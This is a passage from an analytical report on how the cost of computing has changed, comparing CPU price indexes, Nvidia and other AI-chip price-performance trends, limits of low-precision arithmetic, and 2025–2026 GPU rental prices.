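A single trend from 2015 to 2022 averages a flat stretch with a recovery, so both look like slow progress. The version with three breaks fits all four tests slightly better. An extra break always improves the fit, but the change of slope in 2017 is also statistically clear for many integer tasks and one floating-point task. After 2017, the results for single tasks are still too uncertain to rule out the possibility that there was no fall at all.

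This weakens the claim that CPUs have stopped getting cheaper. The later rate, 14% a year, is more relevant to a forecast and is slow only by the standards of computing. But it is less than half the rate from 2000 to 2005, so the appendix does not support the view that CPUs have kept getting cheaper as quickly as before.

Coyle and Hampton give inconsistent dates for the start of the slowdown. The working paper's abstract puts it in the mid-2010s "but not earlier", while the abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), puts it in 2010, also "but not earlier". *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) mentions a slight slowdown around 2010 and another since 2015. None of these dates fits their main estimates very well, because those show the average annual fall in cost shrinking from 36% to 19% after 2005, a change that is statistically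 significant in three of the four tests.

The assumed interest rate makes less difference. If it falls gradually from 10% to 3% over the period, the average decline after 2015 is 4.5% a year instead of 3.2%.

Hampton estimates that CPU computing became between 10 and 1,000 times cheaper over two decades, depending on the measure. The rates in the main results give a narrower range, from about 15 times cheaper for one floating-point task to about 530 times for many integer tasks. This gap explains much of the disagreement about whether cheap computing has ended. The price of computing has fallen much further for a company that serves thousands of customers at once than for an engineer waiting for one long calculation to finish.

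### What happens when GPUs count too

Coyle and Hampton also built a combined index of CPUs and GPUs. They had no data on how much of the world's computing each does, so they tried three assumptions about the GPU share. In the cautious version, GPUs do 1% of computing in 2006, and their share grows by 10% a year to reach 5% by the end. In the fast-growth version, the share grows by 30% a year and reaches half. The third version follows the Top500, a list of the world's largest supercomputers, and ends at 45%.

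| Assumed share of GPUs by the end | Fall in cost per year, 2015–22 |
|---|---|
| CPUs only | 3% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 45% (supercomputers) | 13% |
| 50% | 17% |
| GPUs only | 17% |

With a GPU share of half, the index falls 17.4% a year, slightly faster than the 17.0% for GPUs alone. This is because the GPU part of the index had become much cheaper than the CPU part, so moving weight from CPUs to GPUs lowers the average even if neither price changes. The saving is real, but only for someone who can move a program from a CPU to a GPU.

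The index also measures speed differently in its two halves, using the time that real programs take for CPUs and peak speed at 32-bit precision for GPUs. It therefore understates the fall in cost if GPU programs got closer to peak speed over time, and overstates it if they fell further behind.

Assumptions about GPU adoption matter less over a longer period. Hampton estimates that computing was about 100 times cheaper in 2022 than in 2000 under cautious assumptions, and nearly 300 times cheaper if adoption was rapid. When the trend is allowed to change in 2013 and 2017, even the cautious index falls by 14% a year after 2017, and the rapid-adoption index falls by 25%. A separate index of cloud prices also fell more slowly after the mid-2010s.

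The combined index supports Coyle and Hampton's conclusion that computing as a whole has kept getting cheaper quickly, if enough work has moved to GPUs. It cannot show the same for general-purpose computing.

### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that the gap between CPUs and other chips is likely to keep widening. For decades, they argue, CPUs benefited from a self-reinforcing cycle in which better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Almost everyone used the same kind of processor, so a small user with an unusual program benefited from research that a much bigger market had financed.

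The cycle can also run backwards. If CPUs improve slowly, people replace them less often, and those whose work suits specialised chips switch to them. CPU makers then have less money for the next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth cite Intel's chief executive, who said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five or six years instead of every four. US smartphone owners upgraded every 23 months in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018.

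The most useful part of their paper is a model of when a specialised chip is worth designing. A specialised chip costs more per unit because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. They put the cost of making one at about $80 million in 2018 with the newest technology, or $30 million with an older process. They compare buying one specialised chip and keeping it with spending the same money over the same period on a series of CPUs, each better than the last. When CPUs improve quickly, the later ones make up much of the difference in performance, so a specialised chip is worth designing only if it starts with a huge lead or sells in large numbers.

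| Advantage of the specialised chip over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

This explains why specialised chips had so little success while CPUs were improving fast. At that time, the designer of a chip twice as fast as a CPU needed to sell a million of them, compared with 81,000 after the slowdown. The result doesn't depend on specialised chips improving, since the model lets both kinds of chip use the newest manufacturing process.

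Not all work can move to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suitable: many parts can run in parallel, the steps are predictable, the chip seldom has to fetch data from memory, and low precision is good enough. The GPU in their comparison runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does around 100 times as many calculations per clock cycle. It can move five to ten times as much data at once, but the data takes at least six times as many cycles to arrive, so the GPU suits programs whose data requests are easy to predict. An expert they interviewed said that people had long wanted a specialised processor for databases, but that database calculations were poorly suited to one.

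Some users would remain on CPUs even though a special chip could help them. A scientist with a rare calculation does not need thousands of chips. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips to justify an order, but they have no practical way to order jointly. Thompson and Spanuth think cloud companies could solve part of this problem by paying for the design and renting out the chips.

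The split is plausible, and the combined index above shows how much it can matter. It is less clear whether the split will keep slowing improvement in CPUs. CPUs and AI chips can use the same manufacturing processes, so buyers of AI chips also help pay for process nodes that CPU makers use later or at the same time. The faster fall in computing costs that Coyle and Hampton found after 2017, if it is real, also came just when the reverse cycle should have been taking hold.

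Thompson and Spanuth found that if the trend in factory costs continued, the market could support only one manufacturer of the most advanced chips by some time between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect this to happen, concluding instead that manufacturers would have to slow the release of new nodes well before then, which would slow improvement in CPUs further.

### The dispute over list prices

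Thompson and Spanuth's model uses a disputed figure of 8% a year for the improvement in CPU performance per dollar from 2008 to 2013, based on the US government's producer price index. In an earlier version of a paper on chip prices, Byrne and colleagues found that the official index for microprocessors fell by 8% a year in that period, while their own index fell by 43% a year. If their index is right, CPU improvement hardly slowed, and specialised chips needed much higher sales to be worthwhile than the model implies.

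The 48% may be the annual fall in price rather than the annual growth in performance per dollar. It equals the annual fall in the official index from 2000 to 2004, and Thompson and Spanuth's chart shows price declines. If prices fell by 48% a year, performance per dollar grew by 92% a year, and the slowdown in the official data would be even sharper than they suggest.

The published version of *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) explains why the official index might understate how fast prices fall. The index follows the price of each chip model from one period to the next. Suppose a chip costs $300 both this year and next, when a chip twice as fast comes out at the same price. Neither model's price has changed, so the index shows no fall, although $300 now buys twice the speed.

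This did not matter much while Intel cut the price of old chips whenever better ones came out. Intel cut the list prices of all the desktop chips it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of their release. It did the same for about 60% of chips from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or had instead started giving large customers unlisted discounts.

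They therefore used a statistical method called a hedonic index, which compares different chips after adjusting for quality. They measured quality by SPEC scores and used prices only from a chip's first four quarters on sale, before any hidden discounts could grow. They also tried other versions:

| Fall in price per year | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
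| Adjusted for SPEC scores, newer chips only | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Adjusted for SPEC scores, chips of all ages | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Adjusted for technical features, newer chips only | 41% | 18% | 14% |

All the methods agree until 2004. After that, the answer depends mostly on how one measures quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical features such as clock speed, the number of cores and the amount of memory on the chip, quality appeared almost flat after 2004 and completely flat from 2010 to 2013, much like clock speed itself. They found this implausible because SPEC scores were still rising.

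Flamm thinks the fast decline is probably a statistical error. He argues that a price index must adjust for a chip's features even if it measures speed perfectly, because features can also affect what the chip costs to make. In a simulated market where he knew the true fall in price, leaving out features exaggerated it by a factor of 7.5. He also cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, who added technical features to a SPEC-based index for the years after 2009 and found a much slower decline. His own index, which uses features and chips of all ages, fell by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

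He also objects to using prices only from new chips. Intel's expert told the European Commission that production of a new processor stays low for the first three to five quarters, so the early prices may come from a period when few people were buying.

Retail prices give some evidence independent of Intel's list prices. Flamm's retail index fell by 40% a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004, then by 5% a year until 2006, 20% until 2009 and 16% until late 2010. His earlier work found no clear change after 2006 in the relationship between retail and list prices. Byrne and colleagues reply that shops and small computer makers might pay the list price while big customers get discounts. They cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates from 2003 to 2007. Nobody outside Intel has the contract prices that would settle this.

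Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reports that Byrne and colleagues raised a problem with their own result. If processors had kept getting cheaper so quickly, computers should have too, but the official price index for computers had fallen slowly by historical standards. They suspected that this index also had measurement problems.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the question is the cost of computation. In Byrne and colleagues' data for 2007 to 2013, a chip with a 1% higher SPEC score cost about 2.6% more, so a chip twice as fast cost about six times as much. Their index follows the price of a chip with a fixed score. When better chips came out, a buyer who was happy with last year's speed could choose a chip much lower in the range and save a lot. Someone who always bought a typical new chip saved less per unit of computing.

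Byrne and colleagues found that the average launch price of desktop chips with SPEC scores fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Performance on many tasks rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the typical buyer's cost per unit of performance fell by 31% a year.

Even that may be too fast, because the tested chips became more ordinary. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–04 to $210 in 2010–13, while that of untested chips fell only from $198 to $170. If prices were flat and performance rose by 25% a year, as in Flamm's figures, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by 20% a year. Coyle and Hampton found similar falls of 21% to 22% a year for many tasks in 2005–15. Because they use the prices of new chips, their results are less affected than the official index by list prices that stay fixed as chips age, but hidden discounts could still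 distort them.

For work that can use several cores, CPU costs probably fell by 20% to 30% a year in the decade after clock speeds levelled off. That is far faster than the fall in the official index but slower than Byrne and colleagues' preferred estimate. Their index ends in 2013 and Flamm's in 2014, so neither can show whether the flat years that Coyle and Hampton found soon afterwards were a lasting change.

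## The view that specialised chips carry the decline on

People who hold the middle position accept that CPUs now improve slowly, but expect computing to keep getting cheaper for work that suits an AI accelerator. They expect price-performance there to double about every two years (41% growth a year). Measurements of AI chips since about 2010 mostly support a similar rate. Whether it can last is less clear, because engineers got much of the gain from changes they can make only a few times.

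### How Nvidia made its chips faster

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken down the company's gains in two sets of slides. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) covers a thousandfold increase over ten years in the peak speed at which one chip can run AI models. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) covers a 5,000-fold increase over twelve years.

| Source of the gain | 2012–22 | 2012–24 |
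|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 16 times | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Larger chips | – | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

Lower precision helped most, because arithmetic circuits shrink faster than the numbers they handle. In Dally's example, from an old 45nm process, a circuit that multiplies 32-bit floating-point numbers takes up 4.7 times the area of a 16-bit one and uses 3.4 times the energy. This is probably why he credits lower precision with a 32-fold gain, although the numbers shrank only eightfold, from 32 bits to 4.

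Bigger instructions bring a gain by cutting overhead. Before doing any arithmetic, a chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this at 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5, so 95% of the energy goes on overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. In each clock cycle, the first version multiplied two four-by-four tables of numbers and added a third, which is 64 multiplications and additions (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). One of these matrix instructions does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

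Smaller transistors contributed only a factor of three, or about 10% a year, as Nvidia moved from a 28nm process to a 4nm one. In a talk posted in June 2026 as part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally again attributed most of the gain to other things.

Nearly all of the fivefold gain between 2022 and 2024 came from halving the bits per number again and from joining two chips, each as large as the factory's equipment can make, into one product. Joining two chips makes a faster GPU but takes twice as much silicon, so it does little for price-performance. Dally's figures also show energy efficiency rising 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold, so the newest chip draws about four times as much power as the oldest.

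### Huang's law

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced "a new law" in 2018. In a speech quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, he said GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's law. (Doubling every two years would give less than sixfold.) IEEE Spectrum named the trend Huang's law, according to *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post by Merritt.

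In Huang's 2024 version, AI chips became 1,000 times faster in eight years, or 138% faster a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares chips at different precisions. The 2016 chip does 19 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, while the 2024 chip does 20,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Dividing the second figure by four for the bits and by two for sparsity leaves 2,500 trillion, a 132-fold gain, or 84% a year. This is still very fast, but it measures the speed of a chip without accounting for its price.

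Epoch AI's figure of a seventeenfold gain in price-performance between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and H100 of 2022 seems to have the same problem. The H100 cost six times as much, so it would have to be about 100 times as fast, which it is only with 8-bit numbers or with sparsity. With 16-bit numbers on both chips and no sparsity, price-performance rose a little less than ninefold, or 43% a year instead of 60%.

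### From graphics cards to AI chips

Early measurements found much slower progress. AI Impacts (2017) estimated that performance per dollar for the cheapest 32-bit GPUs rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It checked this against tests of real performance by Passmark, a benchmark website, using archived lists of the 50 GPUs that gave the most for the money. Near the top of those lists, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in 12 years. AI Impacts warned that it had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably favour believable results.

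In a 2019 follow-up for AI Impacts, Asya Bergal found that the rate of improvement depended heavily on the type of arithmetic. Price-performance doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit instructions that multiply and add in one step. The last figure is based on only nine data points.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI compiled a much larger set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found a doubling time of 2.46 years at 32 bits, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. GPUs used in machine learning had a shorter doubling time of 2.07 years, but that figure is based on only 26 models and has an interval of 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could easily be chance. They also suspected that some of the difference came from laboratories buying better GPUs over time, and recommended about 2.5 years as the best estimate.

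That was also the rate in one of the best-known AI forecasts. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and when someone could afford it. Her answer depends on spending, algorithms and the cost of computation. Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, faster than the three to four years she saw between 2008 and 2018. At that assumed rate, a thousandfold fall in cost takes 25 years. It takes 17 years if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, and 44 years at Bergal's 32-bit rate.

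Later studies found that performance per dollar grew about as fast as Cotra assumed, or faster. Epoch AI's estimate in 2024 was around 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*). Del Sozzo and colleagues then studied 102 GPUs that Nvidia made for data centres from 2006 to 2025. Speed at 16 bits grew by 62% a year and release prices by 15%, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year.

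| Study | What it measured | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 32 bits | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs, 32 bits | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 32 bits | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | AI hardware | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32 bits | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16 bits | 41% | 2.0 years |
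| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average AI chip bought, speed times bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

The estimated rates increase down the table partly because researchers moved from graphics cards to chips built for AI and started counting matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat matrix units and ordinary arithmetic units as one series because both compete for the same space on the chip. Epoch AI had tracked them separately and also included many less common devices.

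The 41% figure also has weaknesses. Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find prices for about a third of the GPUs, and they did not adjust prices for inflation, so growth in constant dollars would be a few points higher. On the other hand, Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the series uses their 32-bit speed for those years. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend this choice because those chips had to do 16-bit work with 32-bit circuits. This describes the past fairly, but it means the trend includes a one-time gain from switching from 32 bits to 16.

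Buyers whose programs need 64-bit numbers, as scientific programs often do, have gained much less. Nvidia has been cutting back on 64-bit circuits to make room for AI arithmetic, and the 64-bit speed of its top chip has fallen since the H100. Among GPUs with few 64-bit circuits, 64-bit speed per dollar grew by only 4.9% a year.

### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 index covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Spending in the data rises from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

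The index multiplies speed by the number of bits, so its unit is the bit-operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and both come to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. A chip that only doubles its speed when the bits halve therefore scores no higher at lower precision.

On this measure, a dollar bought 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. In the table, a value of 1 is the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price. The averages and shares are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

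| Quarter | Share of spending on Blackwell chips | Average price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Average price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, when most spending was on H100s. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. By the last quarter of 2025 the move was mostly over, and average price-performance rose by less than 3%.

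So the index covers three years but only one full change of generation. Epoch AI got its interval by resampling the same 12 quarters, which cannot show what would have happened if Blackwell had come a year later or been a smaller improvement. The growth rate also depends on how the line is drawn. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year, because the index fell in 2023 and then rose steeply.

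The unit also doesn't remove all of the gain from lower precision. Blackwell's later version, the GB300, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Epoch AI says the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, and only its 4-bit speed is high enough to give that figure. If the index used the GB300's 8-bit speed instead, the chip would offer less performance per dollar than the earlier GB200, and the fitted trend would fall from 49% to about 40% a year. However, the GB300 also has more memory, which the index doesn't count.

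Google's TPU v6e looks two and a half times as good a buy as the GB300 when Google's and Amazon's chips are priced near what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This pricing hardly affects the growth rate. Fitting the same trend to the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives 48% a year.

Epoch AI also uses a single price for almost every chip throughout the period, so its series leaves out later discounts. Like most long series, it relies on peak speeds.

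Epoch AI's earlier trend of about 37% a year is for leading individual chips. It calculated their prices by dividing the cost of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the prices include the server and the links between chips. The trend measures how fast the best new hardware improves, while the 2026 index also depends on how quickly buyers switch to it. The two rates are compatible, since 37% lies just inside the interval for the index.

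A longer comparison suggests that the recent growth was not a fluke. After inflation, the GB300 offers about 37 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the P100 did nine years earlier, an increase of 49% a year, or 43% using the GB300's 8-bit speed. A doubling time of about two years therefore fairly describes leading Nvidia chips over the past decade, although Epoch AI's own overview, updated in November 2026, still gives 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s.

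### How far precision can fall

A 4-bit number can represent very few values. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus the negatives. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit multiplier to cover a wider range, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

Four-bit precision is enough to train a language model, with some additional techniques. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Its loss, or error in predicting text, stayed within 1% of an 8-bit version's for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at writing code, which the researchers thought might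 be noise.

But they kept about 16% of the main layers at 16 bits, along with the attention calculations that relate words to each other, and training failed when they put every main layer in 4 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several teams, but their model with 8 billion parameters still broke down after 300 billion tokens when all the layers they had chosen for low precision used 4 bits. With the last 15% of the network at 16 bits, the final loss was up to 1.2% worse than with full 16-bit training, and up to 0.8% worse in a larger model of a different design. They say there is still no definitive solution. Weak methods also often looked better than strong ones early in training, so short tests can be misleading.

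Keeping some layers at 16 bits greatly reduces the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic. On a GB200, 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit, but if 15% of the work stays at 16 bits, the whole job runs only about 2.8 times as fast. Using 8 bits for everything would already make it twice as fast, so going from 8 bits to 4 increases speed by about 38% instead of 100%. Running the sensitive layers at 8 bits instead of 16 would raise that gain to about 74%.

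Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. If each halving doubled the speed with no loss of quality, the total gain would be fourfold, or 15% a year over ten years. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go below 4 bits.

*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical analysis. It studies a mathematical model of training in which numbers are rounded up or down at random, so that the errors tend to average out, and it includes a one-bit case. Lower precision always adds error if everything else stays the same, but it also frees computation for a larger model or longer training, which can make up for the loss. In this analysis, the forward pass, where a model makes its predictions, can stay at a fixed precision as models grow, but the backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, needs more bits. Parts of training may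 therefore be able to use very low precision, but the analysis doesn't suggest that chips can keep halving the bits everywhere.

### What else could keep prices falling

The gains from cutting instruction overhead are running out, as are those from lower precision. After Nvidia introduced matrix instructions, overhead fell to about a fifth of their energy or less, so removing all of it would save at most about a fifth. Without matrix units and lower precision, the speed of AI hardware has grown by about 20% a year, according to Epoch AI. If chip prices kept rising, price-performance would grow more slowly than that.

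Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that GPUs are reaching their limits. Dan Fu replied, in a post summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that programs leave much of the capacity of today's chips unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. Such a gain would help users, but better performance from improved programs on the same chip doesn't show that chips are still improving.

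Dally expects Huang's law to continue. In his 2024 slides, he forecasts a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, better number formats and moving data less, but he gives no date. If the gain took ten years, it would add 26% a year, and another 10% a year from smaller transistors would bring the total to 38%. That is about the rate the middle position requires, though Dally is forecasting energy efficiency and not price. Part of the forecast gain also depends on number formats, where the easiest gains have already been made.

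Memory could be the tighter limit. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the rate at which data can move between a GPU and its memory, per dollar, grew by only 5% to 8% a year. Using fewer bits per number has eased this problem, because the same connection carries twice as many numbers when each is half as long. But that gain also ends when precision stops falling.

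Operations per second can understate progress too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a November 2026 estimate that also accounts for memory and links between chips. By this estimate, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This implies that the average unit of 8-bit computing power became about 77% more useful for running agents. However, these figures cover all the chips in use and do not measure how much capacity a dollar buys.

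Competition could also lower chip prices without better technology. Google and its chip partner Broadcom have started selling TPUs to outside customers, and Broadcom's TPU shipments reached about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026. If TPUs cost much less than Nvidia chips with the same performance, or if Nvidia has to cut its margins to compete, buyers will get more computation per dollar. That depends on suppliers having enough chips to compete on price.

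## The view that scarcity will make computing dearer

Some people expect computing to get more expensive even while chips improve, because competition lowers prices only when suppliers have chips to spare, and for much of 2026 hardly any did. In the long run, competition tends to pull prices down towards the cost of production. But chip factories, memory plants and power connections take years to build. Until they are ready, buyers must bid for existing capacity, and the price depends on what the computing is worth to them.

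### Where the rent on an H100 goes

The cost of making a chip, the seller's margin and the price of renting the chip can move separately. The table below breaks down the hourly rent on an H100, using the earlier example's assumptions (a four-year life, 10% interest and constant use). The rents are one-year contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

| Part of the hourly rent | October 2025 | March 2026 |
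|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing the chip | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Nvidia's research, overheads and profit | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Rest of the server, network and storage | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Electricity | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Left for the rental company | $0.48 | $1.13 |
| Total rent | $1.70 | $2.35 |

The rental company's share has to cover buildings, staff and idle hours as well as profit. That share more than doubled in five months, although the chips were the same and had already been paid for. Nvidia's share is about 80% of what buyers paid for the chip, but this figure is rough because the estimates of the chip's price and manufacturing cost come from different years.

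For a renter whose programs reach 40% of peak speed, the price of 10¹⁸ operations rose from $1.19 to $1.65. AI chips have been improving by 49% a year, so this increase cancels about ten months of progress.

### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis) set out the case for much larger increases in a 2026 essay. He starts from the revenue of the AI company Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year. He expects $100 billion to $150 billion by the end of 2026, so another year like the last would bring it to around $1 trillion. The computing capacity of the leading AI companies grows only about threefold a year, which he breaks down into three factors:

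- **1.4 from better chips.** This is the pace of Moore's law.
- **1.2 from new factories.** The supply of EUV machines, which print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, limits this factor until at least 2030.
- **1.8 from other devices.** AI is taking over factory capacity that used to make chips for phones and computers.

The last factor, AI's growing share of chip production, will soon stop adding much. Patel expects AI's share of production on N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Taking the remaining 14% would raise AI's supply by only a sixth. Better chips and new factories alone would increase capacity 1.7-fold a year.

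If revenue grows tenfold and capacity threefold, each unit of computing has to bring in 3.3 times as much money. A formula shows the ways this could happen:

Revenue = C × s × p ÷ (1 − m)

C is the company's computing capacity, s is the share of it that serves customers, and p is what the company pays per unit of computing. The margin, m, is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers.

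Patel thinks s is already about half or more at OpenAI, up from a quarter in 2024, and that the companies don't want to raise it because they need the rest to develop better models. He puts Anthropic's margin at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% for its Fable model in 2026. With s and p fixed, another tenfold rise in revenue would require a margin of 94%, which he finds hard to believe in a competitive market. If s and the margin stayed the same instead, p, the price of computing, would have to rise 3.3-fold in a year, undoing three years of improvement in AI chips.

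The formula also shows a weakness in the argument. Raising the margin from 40% to 80% triples the revenue from each dollar of computing. Combined with a tripling of capacity, that gives ninefold growth, so almost none of the past year's tenfold growth required a rise in the price of computing. And if customers won't pay enough to support a 3.3-fold rise in price, revenue won't grow tenfold. Patel concedes that there is no deep reason why it must.

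Spending figures alone don't show whether computing is getting dearer, because spending also rises when companies buy more of it. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grows fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's grows threefold. If both companies tripled their capacity each year, the average price Anthropic paid for computing rose by a third a year, while the price OpenAI paid stayed the same.

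### Could an H100 rent for $250,000 a year?

Patel also argues that smarter AI makes every chip more valuable. If an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, he thinks it should rent for over $250,000 a year, or 15 times the spot price.

Spread over every hour of the year, $250,000 is $28.54 an hour. A fifteenth of that is $1.90, which is a low rental price for late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for an H100 on 28 November, and from that price the increase would be a little under tenfold. But a chip can work more than four times as many hours a year as an engineer, so if the AI matched a person hour for hour, its work would be worth more than $250,000 a year.

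The bigger problem, as one reader of Patel's essay pointed out, is that $250,000 is the value of the work, not the price of the chip. An employer who would pay that much for an engineer won't pay it for a chip if another owner offers one for $50,000. Rents would reach an engineer's salary only if there were enough work of that value to fill nearly every chip, because the least valuable job that still gets a chip determines the price. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models. Paying $250,000 a year for each would cost $8 trillion to $43 trillion a year.

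Patel anticipates some of this. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because people specialise and create new kinds of work, and he thinks the same might hold for AIs working as engineers. His readers replied that immigrants also spend their wages and AIs don't, and that companies can copy an AI far faster than an economy can find new jobs for it. They also noted that US engineers' pay reflects living costs and immigration rules unrelated to chips.

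One reader guessed that the $250,000 might drop to $50,000 once coding agents were common. But $50,000 a year works out to $5.71 an hour, still almost twice the November price. Someone could therefore reject most of Patel's estimate and still expect rents to rise a lot, if one H100 can run such an AI.

### What happened to rents in 2026

Rental prices are easy to misread because they describe different markets. A list price is the rate a cloud company advertises, and a spot price is the rate for spare capacity available immediately. Most of the market pays contract prices, which are negotiated privately, usually for rentals of at least six months. SemiAnalysis warns that list prices often change only after contract prices have moved.

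Contract prices rose first. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. By then, capacity available without a contract had sold out for every type of GPU, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters. The rise was partly a recovery from earlier falls. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April 2026, down from $2.70 to $3.40 in early 2023.

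List prices then rose too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, raised its price for a machine with eight H200s (an H100 with more memory) from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* (2026). The cloud company Nebius announced increases of 17% to 21% for its GPUs from 1 October, the Chinese site 钛媒体 reported in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Nebius also raised its rates for CPUs by 25% and for the accompanying memory by 41%, so the increases reached general-purpose computing as well.

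The B200, a Blackwell chip, is harder to price. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, includes two indexes of its rental price, one from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rentals, and the other from SemiAnalysis.

| Chip and source | Kind of price | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SemiAnalysis | One-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | 38% |
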